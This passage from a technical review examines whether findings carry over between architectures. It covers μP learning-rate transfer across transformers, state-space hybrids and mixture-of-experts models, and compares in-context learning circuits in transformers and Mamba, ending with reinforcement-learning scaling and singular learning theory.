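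Yang and colleagues report two flaws in that comparison. The baseline mistakenly used a different way of encoding positions. The μP model also diverged so often that they trained it with 32-bit numbers, while the baseline used 16-bit ones. Some of the improvement may therefore not come from μP, but the experiment showed that settings found on a model with 40 million parameters can work for one with 6.7 billion.

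They did not expect settings that mainly limit overfitting, such as dropout, to transfer, because these also depend on the amount of data. Transfer to deeper networks was also less reliable, and it worked for only one of two common placements of the normalization layers.

### Which laboratories use it

*Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A among the models whose published recipes use a variant of μP. The evidence for other commercial models is indirect. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files for Grok-2 suggest it was trained with μP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites *Tensor Programs V*, which OpenAI staff coauthored.

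Developers can use μP's multipliers without tuning a small model and copying the result to a larger one. The developers of Falcon-H1, a hybrid with up to 34 billion parameters, jointly tuned 35 multipliers for different components. Seo and colleagues say that they did this to stabilize training and improve performance, and that developers of hybrids generally still tune each size separately.

*Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Korean company Kakao used μP transfer to choose the learning rate for a mixture-of-experts model with 155 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. In such a model, each token passes through only a few of many small feedforward networks, called experts. Kakao first tried nine learning rates on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. With μP, the rate that worked best there was also best at 2.2, 8 and 30.7 billion parameters,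 while without it the best rate shifted.

Each of these runs used only 1.3 billion tokens, and the best learning rate also depends on the length of training. Kakao trained small models for longer, fitted a power law to the best rates and extrapolated it to 10 trillion tokens. The final run took about 98 times as much computation as the runs behind this extrapolation. It was stable, but Kakao trained the full model at only one setting, so we can't tell how close that setting was to the best one.

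### Weight decay takes over

The derivation of the $1/n$ rule assumes that the changes to a unit's weights line up with its inputs. Kosson and colleagues tested this assumption over whole training runs. They write the relative change in a layer's output $Y$ as

$$\frac{\|\Delta Y\|}{\|Y\|}=\frac{\alpha_{\Delta W}}{\alpha_W}\cdot\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}$$

Here $\alpha_{\Delta W}$ measures how well the weight update lines up with the layer's inputs, and $\alpha_W$ does the same for the weights themselves. μP assumes that updates line up well and weights line up only by chance, as they do at the start of training. The ratio $\alpha_{\Delta W}/\alpha_W$ should then be about $\sqrt n$, or 16 at a width of 256 and 45 at 2,048. To compensate, μP makes the relative weight change 2.8 times smaller in the wider network, so in the example above it falls from 1.6% to 0.57% per step.

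In transformers modeled on LLaMA, the ratio started at a value that depended on width but soon fell to about 1 at every width. One reason is batch size. An update combines the gradients from all the tokens in a batch. Each token's own contribution aligns with its input, while the other tokens' contributions interfere at random. If the gradients of the $B$ tokens are unrelated, the total effect of the other tokens is larger than the token's own by a factor of about $\sqrt{B/n}$, or about 23 with a million tokens per batch and a width of 2,048. Early in training, the gradients from different tokens are similar, so the alignment assumption holds for a while.

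Once the ratio is about 1 everywhere, wide and narrow networks need the same relative weight changes, so μP makes the changes in wide networks too small. Weight decay can correct this. It multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Eventually this shrinking balances the growth from the updates, and the relative weight change becomes proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 at a width of 256 and stays at 0.1 at a width of 2,048, where μP divides $\eta$ by 8, the relative change is 2.8 times too small. If we instead raise $\lambda$ to 0.8 at the larger width, $\eta\lambda$ stays the same and so does the relative change. Researchers call this second option independent weight decay.

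Several groups had already noticed that μP works best with independent weight decay. Kosson and colleagues confirmed this on models of up to a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, where standard weight decay gave poor transfer.

Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly acts as a form of warmup, the common practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it. With independent weight decay, μP makes a wide network's updates smaller at first and has little effect on them later. To test this, they removed μP's learning rate scaling and added an extra warmup that rose exponentially. Learning rates then transferred well, although this warmup could need tuning and was less stable at high rates. A longer linear warmup did not work. They call the combination of μP and independent weight decay perfectly valid, but μP's derivation explains only the start of training, and using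 μP without adjusting the weight decay would give poor transfer on long runs.

### The embedding layer

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, asked which of μP's rules matter. Their standard baseline already scales every learning rate as $1/n$, so they did not test the rule for hidden layers. With Adam, μP differs from this baseline in four ways: the learning rate of the embeddings, the learning rate of the normalization layers, the initial size of the output weights, and the scaling of attention. They trained transformers with all 16 combinations of these differences, at widths from 128 to 2,048.

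They judged each combination by how well a simple formula fitted the losses, whether a slightly wrong learning rate did more or less harm as the network widened, and how low the loss would eventually get. Keeping the embedding learning rate fixed was enough to make the baseline match μP on all three. Lowering the embedding rate in μP brought back the baseline's unstable training. Switching μP to the lower rate partway through a run left the final loss 0.1 to 0.2 higher, and earlier switches did more harm.

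The other changes had smaller or less consistent effects. For example, attention scaling made transfer more fragile both when Kalra and Barkeshli added it to the baseline and when they removed it from μP. Embeddings that learn too slowly make training unstable. This is surprising, since one would expect the later layers to compensate, and Kalra and Barkeshli don't fully explain it. Their transformers had at most about a billion parameters, and they trained each configuration with only one random seed.

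These findings conflict less with those of Kosson and colleagues than they first appear to, because the two groups tested different parts of the recipe. Kosson's group varied the learning rate of the hidden layers and left the embeddings alone, while Kalra and Barkeshli did the reverse and used a form of independent weight decay throughout. The groups do differ on how much weight decay matters. Kalra and Barkeshli found that some combinations transferred reliably without it, and that it could not fix an unstable one.

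They also found a problem with both μP and the baseline. The theory assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows. In practice, larger models train on more data, and when the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the number of steps grows roughly as $n^2$. In this setting, transfer became less robust as they increased the weight decay.

### A single learning rate that did better

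A group at Shanghai AI Laboratory got better results without μP. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained mixture-of-experts models at four sizes and fitted one formula for the best overall learning rate:

$$\eta = 38.5\,N^{-0.22}D^{-0.35}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Doubling the model lowers the rate by 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by 22%. They compared this with an extended version of μP on models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The fitted rate did better at both sizes. After a final phase on higher-quality data, the smaller model answered 43.5% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 42.2% for its μP counterpart.

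The result may reflect changes in the architecture since 2022. The models used QK-norm, which rescales queries and keys to a standard size before the model compares them. Zhou and colleagues found that attention scores blew up as the networks widened, as Yang and colleagues had found, but only in models without QK-norm. Separate learning rates for the embeddings, router, hidden layers and output also brought almost no improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the importance of the embedding rate in Kalra and Barkeshli's models.

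However, the comparison doesn't isolate μP's width rules. The proxy already had 2 billion parameters, half as many as the smaller target, so the correction for width was modest. The μP settings also relied on separate rules for extrapolating from 200 to 500 billion tokens, which could have caused the difference.

### State-space layers

μP's theoretical guarantee covers only networks built from the permitted operations. In 2024 Leena Chennuru Vankadara and colleagues showed that three operations in Mamba's state-space layer violate the theory's conditions. They derived special scaling rules for such layers.

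Seo and colleagues compared these rules with plain μP on seven architectures: a pure transformer, a pure Mamba model and five hybrids. They trained each at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024. With plain μP, the best learning rate stayed the same across widths for all seven. With the special rules, it shifted in the six architectures that contain state-space layers, and with standard scaling it shifted in all seven. The learning rates they tried were about a factor of three apart, so small shifts would not have shown up, though a finer search also found a broad optimum around the same value.

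With plain μP, the best learning rate also stayed the same across depths from 4 to 32 layers and in models of up to 1.24 billion parameters. Seo and colleagues then trained smaller versions of Nemotron-H, a hybrid that NVIDIA designed for production, at widths from 256 to 1,024. The best rate again stayed the same with μP but fell by a factor of three with standard scaling, where reusing the small model's rate raised the loss by 1.9%. This test of μP was weaker than the others because it included only three learning rates and the lowest was always the best, so the true optimum could have been lower and changed with width.

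None of these hybrids passed the usual test for a correct μP implementation, which checks that the typical size of the activations doesn't change with width. Learning rates can therefore transfer even when the condition behind the theory fails.

Seo and colleagues attribute this to Adam. One of the special rules raises the learning rate of the parameters that control how quickly the memory fades, to compensate for their gradients shrinking in very wide networks. The derivation of that rule assumes that the memory grows with width, and it uses a more exact version of the layer than the standard Mamba software does. In the standard version, the gradients don't shrink this way. Adam also evens out differences in gradient size by itself, so the special rule overcorrects.

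Transfer depended on the optimizer. Seo and colleagues also tried Muon, which normalizes the update to a whole weight matrix instead of each weight separately. With Muon's own recommended scaling, the best learning rate changed. Kakao also used Muon and found that the best rate stayed the same, but it applied μP's scaling to models without state-space layers, so the two results don't contradict each other.

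In Seo and colleagues' hybrids, removing weight decay changed the loss by at most 0.4%. This seems to conflict with Kosson and colleagues' findings, but Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their 2,000-step runs were too short to cover the period when weight decay matters. With a learning rate of 0.001 and $\lambda=0.1$, weight decay shrinks the initial weights by 18% in 2,000 steps, and by 85% in the roughly 19,000 steps that Kosson and colleagues used.

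Their batches were also much smaller, at about 8,000 tokens instead of a million. By the formula above, interference between tokens at a width of 2,048 would be about twice a token's own effect, instead of 23 times. μP's assumptions may therefore have held for longer in the hybrids. One 1.24-billion-parameter hybrid trained on 24.9 billion tokens without trouble, but only at a single learning rate, so this run doesn't show whether the best learning rate had moved.

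### Mixture-of-experts models

*μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes extending μP to mixture-of-experts models as an open challenge. A designer can widen the whole network, widen the experts, add experts or send each token to more experts, but the original μP rules cover only changes in width. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) reports that learning rates transferred on web text with two common ways of weighting the experts' outputs.

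In *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, Vankadara, Haas and colleagues (2026) derived μP's rules for three ways of enlarging a model and found that the rules do not always make learning rates transfer. Learning rates transferred when the number of experts stayed fixed. When the number of experts and the number used per token grew with the width, the best learning rate often shifted, and larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones.

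They trace this to the step that averages the experts' outputs. Before training, the experts' contributions point in unrelated directions, so their average shrinks as one over the square root of the number of experts. Going from 16 active experts to 256 cuts it to a quarter. The changes that come directly from training the experts' output weights share a common direction, so their average doesn't shrink. The relative size of the two averages therefore changes with scale, and a small model no longer reliably predicts how a large one will behave.

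The remedy depends on whether the experts get wider as their number grows. If they keep the same width, their output weights get a larger initial variance, in proportion to the number of experts. If they get wider too, they all start from identical weights, and the router, which assigns tokens to experts, makes them diverge. With these changes, learning rates transferred both in small image classifiers and in GPT-style models trained on 2.5 billion tokens. Kakao didn't need these changes, perhaps because it added experts without sending each token to more of them, so the average was always over the same number of terms.

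In *Complete-muE*, Peng, Dibua and colleagues (2026) at Adobe go further and tune only an ordinary model without experts. This is difficult because each expert receives only some of the tokens. With 64 experts and 8 active per token, an expert processes about an eighth of each batch and an eighth of the training data. Doubling the number of active experts doubles both. A larger batch calls for a higher learning rate, while a longer training run calls for a lower one, so they argue that the two corrections roughly cancel. In their tests on language models and image generators, the best settings changed only slightly. They expected some change because an expert that receives more tokens per step also gets a less noisy gradient.

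## In-context learning without attention

Seo and colleagues found that μP works for hybrids even where its theory doesn't apply. Explanations of what happens inside a trained transformer may or may not also carry over to other architectures. In-context learning means getting better at a task from examples in the input, with no change to the weights. It is a good test case because researchers first explained it with a mechanism made of attention heads.

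In the simplest form of in-context learning, the induction pattern, a model that has seen "A B … A" predicts "B". The induction circuit in Hoogland and colleagues' transformer does this.

### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two attention heads in different layers form such a circuit. The first head copies information about each token into the next position, so the vector at B also records that A came before it. When A appears again, the second head (the induction head) attends to B, because the record there matches the current token, and raises the score of B as the next token. This works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

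Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed during a short period early on, when the models also gained most of their in-context learning ability. They measured this ability by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. They proposed that induction heads, including looser ones that match similar tokens, account for most in-context learning in large transformers. Removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small attention-only models, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

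Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues later studied how the circuit forms in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). They found that in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length.

The loss comparison works for any model that predicts tokens. By that measure, even the ideal coin predictor learns in context, though it stores only two counts. A purely recurrent model, however, has no induction heads. We therefore need to ask separately whether a model without attention can do the task, whether it uses a similar mechanism and whether it has the same limits. In Marr's terms, the ability belongs to the computational level and the mechanism to the algorithmic level.

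### Which architectures can do it

*Is attention required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2023) trained thirteen architectures from scratch, including transformers, state-space models, convolutional networks and older recurrent networks. Every prompt posed a new problem, such as recalling which symbols were paired, fitting a linear function or assigning points to clusters. All thirteen learned the easiest version of each task.

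The architectures performed differently on harder versions of the tasks. In the hardest linear regression task, only the transformers, Mamba and RetNet (a relative of linear attention) matched ridge regression when given 31 examples. Some older recurrent networks came close, but only with a few training settings.

The longest training prompts had 31 examples. On longer prompts, the transformers and several state-space models often got much worse, whereas an ideal learner would keep improving. The older recurrent networks declined less. Attention therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can use prompts longer than those it was trained on.

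Multilayer perceptrons can learn in context, even though they have no attention or memory and take in the whole prompt at once. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) reports that they came close to the lowest possible error on regression when given enough computation, but that they failed completely once the prompt held more than a few dozen examples.

*Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mamba closely matched transformers both at learning simple functions and on language tasks. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mamba matched transformers at linear regression but did worse at learning decision trees and at retrieving vectors from the prompt.

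Mamba did better than Transformers on a parity task in which two of ten bits determined the label. The relevant pair changed from prompt to prompt, so a model had to infer it from the examples. A two-layer Mamba solved the task, while Transformers did no better than chance, even with 24 layers and a million training steps.

Park and colleagues also tested the models on two artificial languages. GINC comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, and RegBench from randomly generated finite automata, which are simple machines that determine which tokens may come next. MambaFormer is their own hybrid:

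| Model | Accuracy on GINC | Accuracy on RegBench |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 96.4% | 73.5% |
| Mamba | 87.1% | 87.8% |
| Transformer | 84.2% | 98.9% |
| MambaFormer | 79.6% | 99.8% |

The order of the architectures reverses between the two languages, although the GINC scores are too uncertain to rank Mamba against the transformer. A single benchmark can therefore make almost any architecture look like the best in-context learner.

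*Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025) analyzes a task in which the target depends on a single direction of the input. It proves that a simplified Mamba, trained by a gradient-based method, needs about as many examples in the prompt as a softmax transformer. Mamba's gating, which lets the input control the memory update, is essential to the result.

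### How Mamba does induction

A Mamba layer mixes tokens in two places. A short convolution combines each token with the three before it, and the result then enters the layer's long-term memory. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) examined how a 130-million-parameter Mamba language model uses these parts to complete "A B … A" with "B".

They ran the model on the original sequence and on a copy with a different token in place of B. They then inserted a single internal value from the altered run into the original run and measured how far the score of B fell. Replacing the memory of layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, whether the two A's were 8 or 128 tokens apart. If the other scores stay the same, a drop of 8 points cuts the odds of B by a factor of about 3,000. Replacing the memory of layer 20 lowered the score by at most 2 points, and most of the other 22 layers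 had little effect.

Nearly all of the effect in layer 17 came from what entered the memory one token after B. At that position, the convolution covers both A and B, and altering either lowered B's score by at least 8 points. So the convolution joins A to B, the memory stores the pair, and the second A retrieves it. Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers use the same algorithm, though they call the comparison qualitative. They don't know why Mamba stores the pair one token late.

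They also compared the features that sparse autoencoders find in Mamba and in Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. The correlation averaged 0.74, almost as high as the 0.76 between two Pythia models with different random seeds. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did, at least for the features that sparse autoencoders can find.

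Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models on a recall task with 32 pairs of keys and values. Given "A 2 C 3 F 9 … C", for example, the model should answer "3". They corrupted the relevant key in the input and then restored the original activation at one position between the first and second layers. In a transformer with an induction circuit, the value token should already carry information about its key at this point, so restoring it should bring back the right answer. The table gives the average probability of the right answer in the largest models:

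| Model | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the final query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 99% | 7% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| DeltaNet | 85% | 1% | 1% | 85% |

The Based model alternates short convolutions with linear attention and behaves like the transformer. Mamba and the recurrent model DeltaNet seem to work differently, because the answer has already reached the query by the end of their first layer.

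Arora and colleagues found that Mamba carries out the two familiar steps within a single layer. In nine of the ten models that learned the task, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the token right after the value. Wang and colleagues had found the same one-token delay in a model trained on ordinary text. Because the two groups studied such different models, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

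Mamba failed this task almost completely without a convolution that covers at least two tokens. It did not need one for a second task, in which a grammar determined which symbols belonged together and the distance between them varied. Without the convolution, the largest model still gave the right answer a probability of 93%, and restoring the value token now recovered most of the lost performance. Training had produced the two-layer arrangement also found in transformers. Which components the model uses depends on the task and on which parts are available, but the two steps of linking and retrieving stay the same.

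### Gather-and-aggregate

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied retrieval in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To answer a multiple-choice question in MMLU, a model has to find the letter of the right answer in the prompt. Bick and colleagues found that it does so in two stages. A gather head collects the content of each answer option at the line break that ends it. At the end of the prompt, an aggregate head in a later layer compares these summaries and draws mainly on the most relevant one.

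They removed the last 14 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, and kept only one head in each of the last two remaining layers. This reduced model still answered 66% of MMLU questions correctly. Removing its gather head lowered the score to 24%, and removing its aggregate head lowered it to 26%, both about what guessing would give. The model's score on tests of general knowledge was 39% in all three cases, so these heads affected retrieval and not what the model knew.

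The full model relies less on any single head. In a test by Bick and colleagues, it correctly looked up a number in a list of 20 word-number pairs 86% of the time. Removing the same gather head lowered its accuracy to 76%, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62%, so other heads evidently helped with the lookup.

We can look for the same stages in a state-space model because its memory update is linear. Each output is a weighted sum of earlier inputs, and we can read these weights like an attention pattern. Bick and colleagues found gather and aggregate heads in two models based on Mamba. When they blocked all connections in these heads except those used to gather and aggregate, MMLU accuracy did not fall.

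Llamba-8B was trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer, so its heads are unsurprisingly in the same layers. Falcon-Mamba-7B is better evidence because it is not a copy of a transformer. Its heads spread their weight over neighboring tokens instead of focusing on one, and it needed four heads to reach 86% of its usual MMLU score, while Llama needed only one aggregate head to reach 98%.

Bick and colleagues contrast their results with those of Arora and colleagues, who they say found that transformers link keys to values while state-space models retrieve directly. That summary omits the later finding that Mamba's convolution links keys to values. Both groups found two steps in both kinds of model, though the steps shared a layer in the small Mamba models and were in different layers in the large ones.

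### The copying limit

Suppose a model with a fixed memory reads 1,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 and then has to repeat them. Each token carries $\log_2 50{,}000\approx15.6$ bits, so the whole text carries about 15,610. Once the model has read the text, its output depends only on the state of its memory. A memory of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible states and can therefore produce at most $2^b$ different outputs. The probability of a perfect copy is at most

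$$\frac{2^b}{50{,}000^{1000}}\approx 2^{\,b-15{,}610}$$

Each missing bit halves the best possible chance of copying the text correctly. With 15,600 bits, that chance is about one in a thousand. Any fixed-size memory fails to copy text beyond some length.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved this for every model with a fixed memory, however many parameters it has and however long it computes. They also proved that a small two-layer transformer can copy very long texts. It finds an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and outputs the token that followed, which is the induction pattern with a longer key. The transformer needs just as many bits of memory, but it has them because its memory grows with the text.

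The transformer's method can fail if the same key occurs twice. In a random text of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $D$, the probability that a key of $n$ tokens repeats is less than $L^2/D^n$. For 300 random letters, this is at most 20% with four-letter keys and below 1% with five-letter keys. When Jelassi and colleagues planted repeated sequences in the input, a trained transformer still worked with repeats of up to four letters but started to fail at five. It had apparently learned to use keys of about the length this calculation suggests.

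### Why models fail long before the limit

The bound is very loose for recurrent models. By the same calculation, the Gated DeltaNet layer that Merrill and colleagues measured could hold 560,000 random tokens in its memory.

One reason such models fail much sooner is that stored items interfere with one another. In the simplest linear-attention memory, the model stores $n$ pairs of keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$ by adding up the matrices $v_ik_i^\top$. If the keys have length one, looking up key $k_j$ returns

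$$v_j+\sum_{i\ne j}(k_i\cdot k_j)\,v_i$$

The unwanted sum comes from the same kind of overlap as in superposition. With random keys in $d$ dimensions, its squared size is about $(n-1)/d$ times that of the answer. For $d=128$, this ratio is 0.24 with 32 pairs and 1 with 129 pairs. Training can produce better keys than random ones, but at most 128 keys can be perpendicular to one another in 128 dimensions, even though the matrix contains 16,384 numbers.

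A model also has to learn to use its memory. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters. Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers. In another experiment, they trained the models on strings of at most 50 letters, then tested them on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters. The transformers' accuracy declined gradually, at a rate that depended on how they encoded position, and one version copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

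The clearest evidence that memory is the problem comes from two versions of a lookup task. In one, the model reads a string and then a query that specifies which part to look up. Mamba did badly on strings longer than those in training. In the other, the query comes first, so the model has very little to remember. Mamba then handled longer strings perfectly and did better than some of the transformers.

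The gap also appears in pretrained models. Given a list of at least 70 names and phone numbers, a Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters looked up numbers more accurately than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Seventy ten-digit numbers contain only about 2,300 bits, far below any plausible limit on the Mamba model's memory. However, Mamba models are slightly better than Pythia models of the same size at predicting ordinary text, so average loss can hide this weakness.

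Some of the gap in average loss is related to recall, however. According to Bick and colleagues, a 2023 study by Simran Arora and colleagues found that recall accounts for most of the performance difference between attention-based models and gated convolutional ones. Arora's group later described a trade-off in which attention gives better recall but needs more computing resources.

### What a few attention layers restore

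Hybrids recover much of the missing ability with little attention. Park and colleagues report that replacing the middle of a four-layer Mamba with a block that includes attention greatly reduced the error on the vector retrieval task, and that MambaFormer came close to the transformer. Adding Mamba to a transformer also helped with parity, where a transformer with one Mamba block at the start learned the task almost as efficiently as Mamba. Seo and colleagues report that the hybrid Nemotron-H uses attention in only about 8% of its layers, and they cite a comparison of 8-billion-parameter models in which a hybrid did better than a pure transformer and ran up to eight times faster.

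In hybrids, the aggregate stage tends to develop in the attention layers during training. Bick and colleagues disabled this function in nine attention heads of the hybrid Zamba2-7B and left its state-space layers untouched. MMLU accuracy fell from 64% to 35%, while scores on knowledge tests stayed at about 70%.

They also tested how much a single attention layer can improve a recurrent model. They trained each layer of a Mamba-based copy of Llama separately. The copy scored 64% on knowledge tests, compared with Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. They then put Llama's original layers back one at a time. Most replacements had no effect or made the model worse, but restoring the layer with the main aggregate heads raised the MMLU score from 33% to 50%. Replacing just one head in that layer, instead of the whole layer, raised it to 44%.

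Bick and colleagues conclude that the retrieval gap lies in a few heads rather than in the whole model. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the best replacement closed half of the gap. It does support their advice to put attention near the middle of a hybrid, where these heads formed in all the models they examined.

The ability to learn in context carried over to every family of models, and the steps of linking and retrieving carried over at least to Mamba, but the capacity of attention and the location of the circuit did not. These differences matter when using findings about transformers to inspect a hybrid, because a test that looks for induction at the value token finds it in a transformer but misses it in Mamba, as the first experiment by Arora and colleagues did. Knowing that the model must link A to B somewhere is still useful, because it led them to check the convolution.

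## Does generality make findings last, and does it make them useless?

The case for architecture-agnostic research is that general ideas, such as the two steps of linking and retrieving, outlast findings about particular components. As an argument, it has four steps:

1. Architectures will change within the useful life of the research.
2. A result that does not mention the architecture does not depend on it.
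3. The result therefore survives the change.
4. What survives is specific enough to act on.

### How fast architectures change

The transformer dates from 2017 and is still the basis of most language models nine years later, so studying attention was a good choice in 2018. A finding also doesn't have to last forever to be useful. Suppose a new design has a 10% chance each year of displacing the current one. A finding tied to the current design would then have a 73% chance of still applying after three years and a 35% chance after ten. A team checking a model due for release next year therefore has little reason to seek general findings, while someone starting a decade of work has good reason to.

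But architectures can change a great deal without anyone abandoning the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, reports that many current language models use mixture-of-experts layers, with 8 to more than 256 experts. These layers complicate activation patching, a standard experiment in which researchers copy an internal value from one run of a model into another. The copied value can change which experts the router picks in later layers, so researchers can't easily separate the value's own effect from the effect of the new experts. Hybrids such as Kimi K3 go further and replace some of the attention layers.

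Both kinds of model keep the residual stream, the softmax output and next-token pretraining. So far, individual components have changed often enough to break some research tools, but the overall design has lasted.

### What a statement can leave out and still depend on

The second step is safest for results about data alone, such as the entropy of English text, which doesn't depend on neural networks. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) argues more broadly that training one architecture on different datasets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations. For example, Simon and colleagues describe diffusion models, some built on transformers and others on convolutional networks, that turned the same starting noise into nearly identical images. They also warn that the apparent convergence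 of representations depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

A result that doesn't mention architecture can still depend on how the network was trained. The lower bound for learning parities holds for any architecture trained by noisy gradient descent, but Gaussian elimination avoids it when the labels are clean. A recurrent network has to keep different beliefs distinct because it must predict every later token, and it could drop most of those distinctions if it were graded only on one yes-or-no answer at the end. The learning coefficient describes the loss on one fixed data source, so its meaning is unclear if the source keeps changing.

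These assumptions matter because the training recipe can change while the architecture stays the same. This has already happened with reasoning models such as o1, which made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training. Reinforcement learning uses neither the next-token loss nor a fixed dataset.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. Suppose a model tries method A, which works half the time, on nine problems in ten, and method B, which always works, on the tenth. Training favors B, so before long most of the attempts the model learns from use B. The model therefore influences the data that shape it. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, say that any foundational theory of how data determine a network's structure must account for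 this.

For singular learning theory, this took a new theorem. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, replace the loss with regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the return the agent gets. The recorded experience may come from earlier versions of the agent, so they reweight it:

$$G_n(w)=\frac{\rho_1g_1+\rho_2g_2+\dots+\rho_ng_n}{n},\qquad \rho_i=\frac{P(\text{sequence }i\mid w)}{P(\text{sequence }i\mid w_i)}$$

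Here $g_i$ is the regret of the $i$-th recorded sequence of actions and events. The fraction $\rho_i$ is the probability of that sequence under the weights $w$ divided by its probability under the weights $w_i$ that produced it. If a sequence has probability 0.1 under $w_i$ and 0.3 under $w$, it counts three times. The environment's probabilities cancel, so we don't need to know them to compute $\rho_i$.

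Elliott and colleagues proved that the free energy is again approximately $nG_n+\lambda\log n$. An idealized learner should therefore start with simple policies that have high regret and move to more complex ones with lower regret. Unlike the original theory, the theorem requires that no sequence of events yield more reward than the best policy gets on average from the same starting point. A maze with fixed walls meets this condition, but a game that offers either a sure 0.9 points or a coin toss for 2 points does not, because the toss is worth 1 point on average and a lucky player gets 2. The theorem could therefore cover a language model that writes proofs for an automatic checker, but generally not one that interacts with unpredictable users or websites.

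Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction on a 15-layer convolutional network that steered a mouse to cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese appeared in the top-left corner much more often than anywhere else. The network first moved up or left at random. Next it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and finally it learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. Over 25 runs, the mean LLC in these stages was 28, 126 and 329, and regret fell sharply at each transition. They had picked the settings that most often produced all three stages, and with some other settings the middle one never appeared.

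This is good evidence that the theory's central idea can still hold when both the architecture and the training method change, at least in a toy problem. But the old result did not carry over automatically, so Elliott and colleagues had to prove a new one. They say that the new result's relation to gradient descent is still an open question.

The definition of a belief state needs no such change. Ehrlich and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers arrived at the same object independently, in work on decisions with incomplete information dating to 1965. But a network's reason to represent belief states depends on its training objective. A next-token predictor loses accuracy if it merges two beliefs that predict different text, while an agent trained for reward can merge them without loss if both always call for the same actions. For example, an agent that only has to decide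 whether to carry an umbrella can treat a 70% and a 90% chance of rain alike. We therefore can't assume that the geometry found in next-token predictors will also appear in agents, or that a language model will keep all of it through reinforcement learning.

Scaling laws change shape. A score such as the share of problems solved has a ceiling, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve instead of a power law. One form of this curve is

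$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

where $R_0$ is the score before reinforcement learning, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation that brings half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets the steepness. When the researchers fitted a power law to the range from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU hours, it predicted an eventual score of 1.0, but the actual curve leveled off near 0.65. With a lot of computation, the remaining distance to the ceiling does shrink as a power law with exponent $B$. The derivations from text statistics can't supply this exponent, though, because the reward doesn't measure how well the model predicts text.

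It is also hard to tell which curve is right. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a logarithmic one that has no ceiling. Both fit the measured range almost perfectly. In mathematics they made reliable predictions for up to twice as much computation, but predictions for coding and planning varied more. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that the data barely constrained the ceiling, because running every model long enough to reach it would have required far more computation. It instead relates the gains from reinforcement learning to the size of the pretrained model and the number of tokens it was trained on, so theories of pretraining may still matter indirectly.

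μP's $1/n$ rule concerns how far a gradient step moves a layer's output, so in principle it applies wherever the gradient comes from. Practitioners can also use some regularities without a theory. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate all follow power laws in the amount of computation. Gaussian equivalence is less likely to carry over, because its theorems generally assume that the examples come independently from one fixed distribution.

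### When a true statement stops applying

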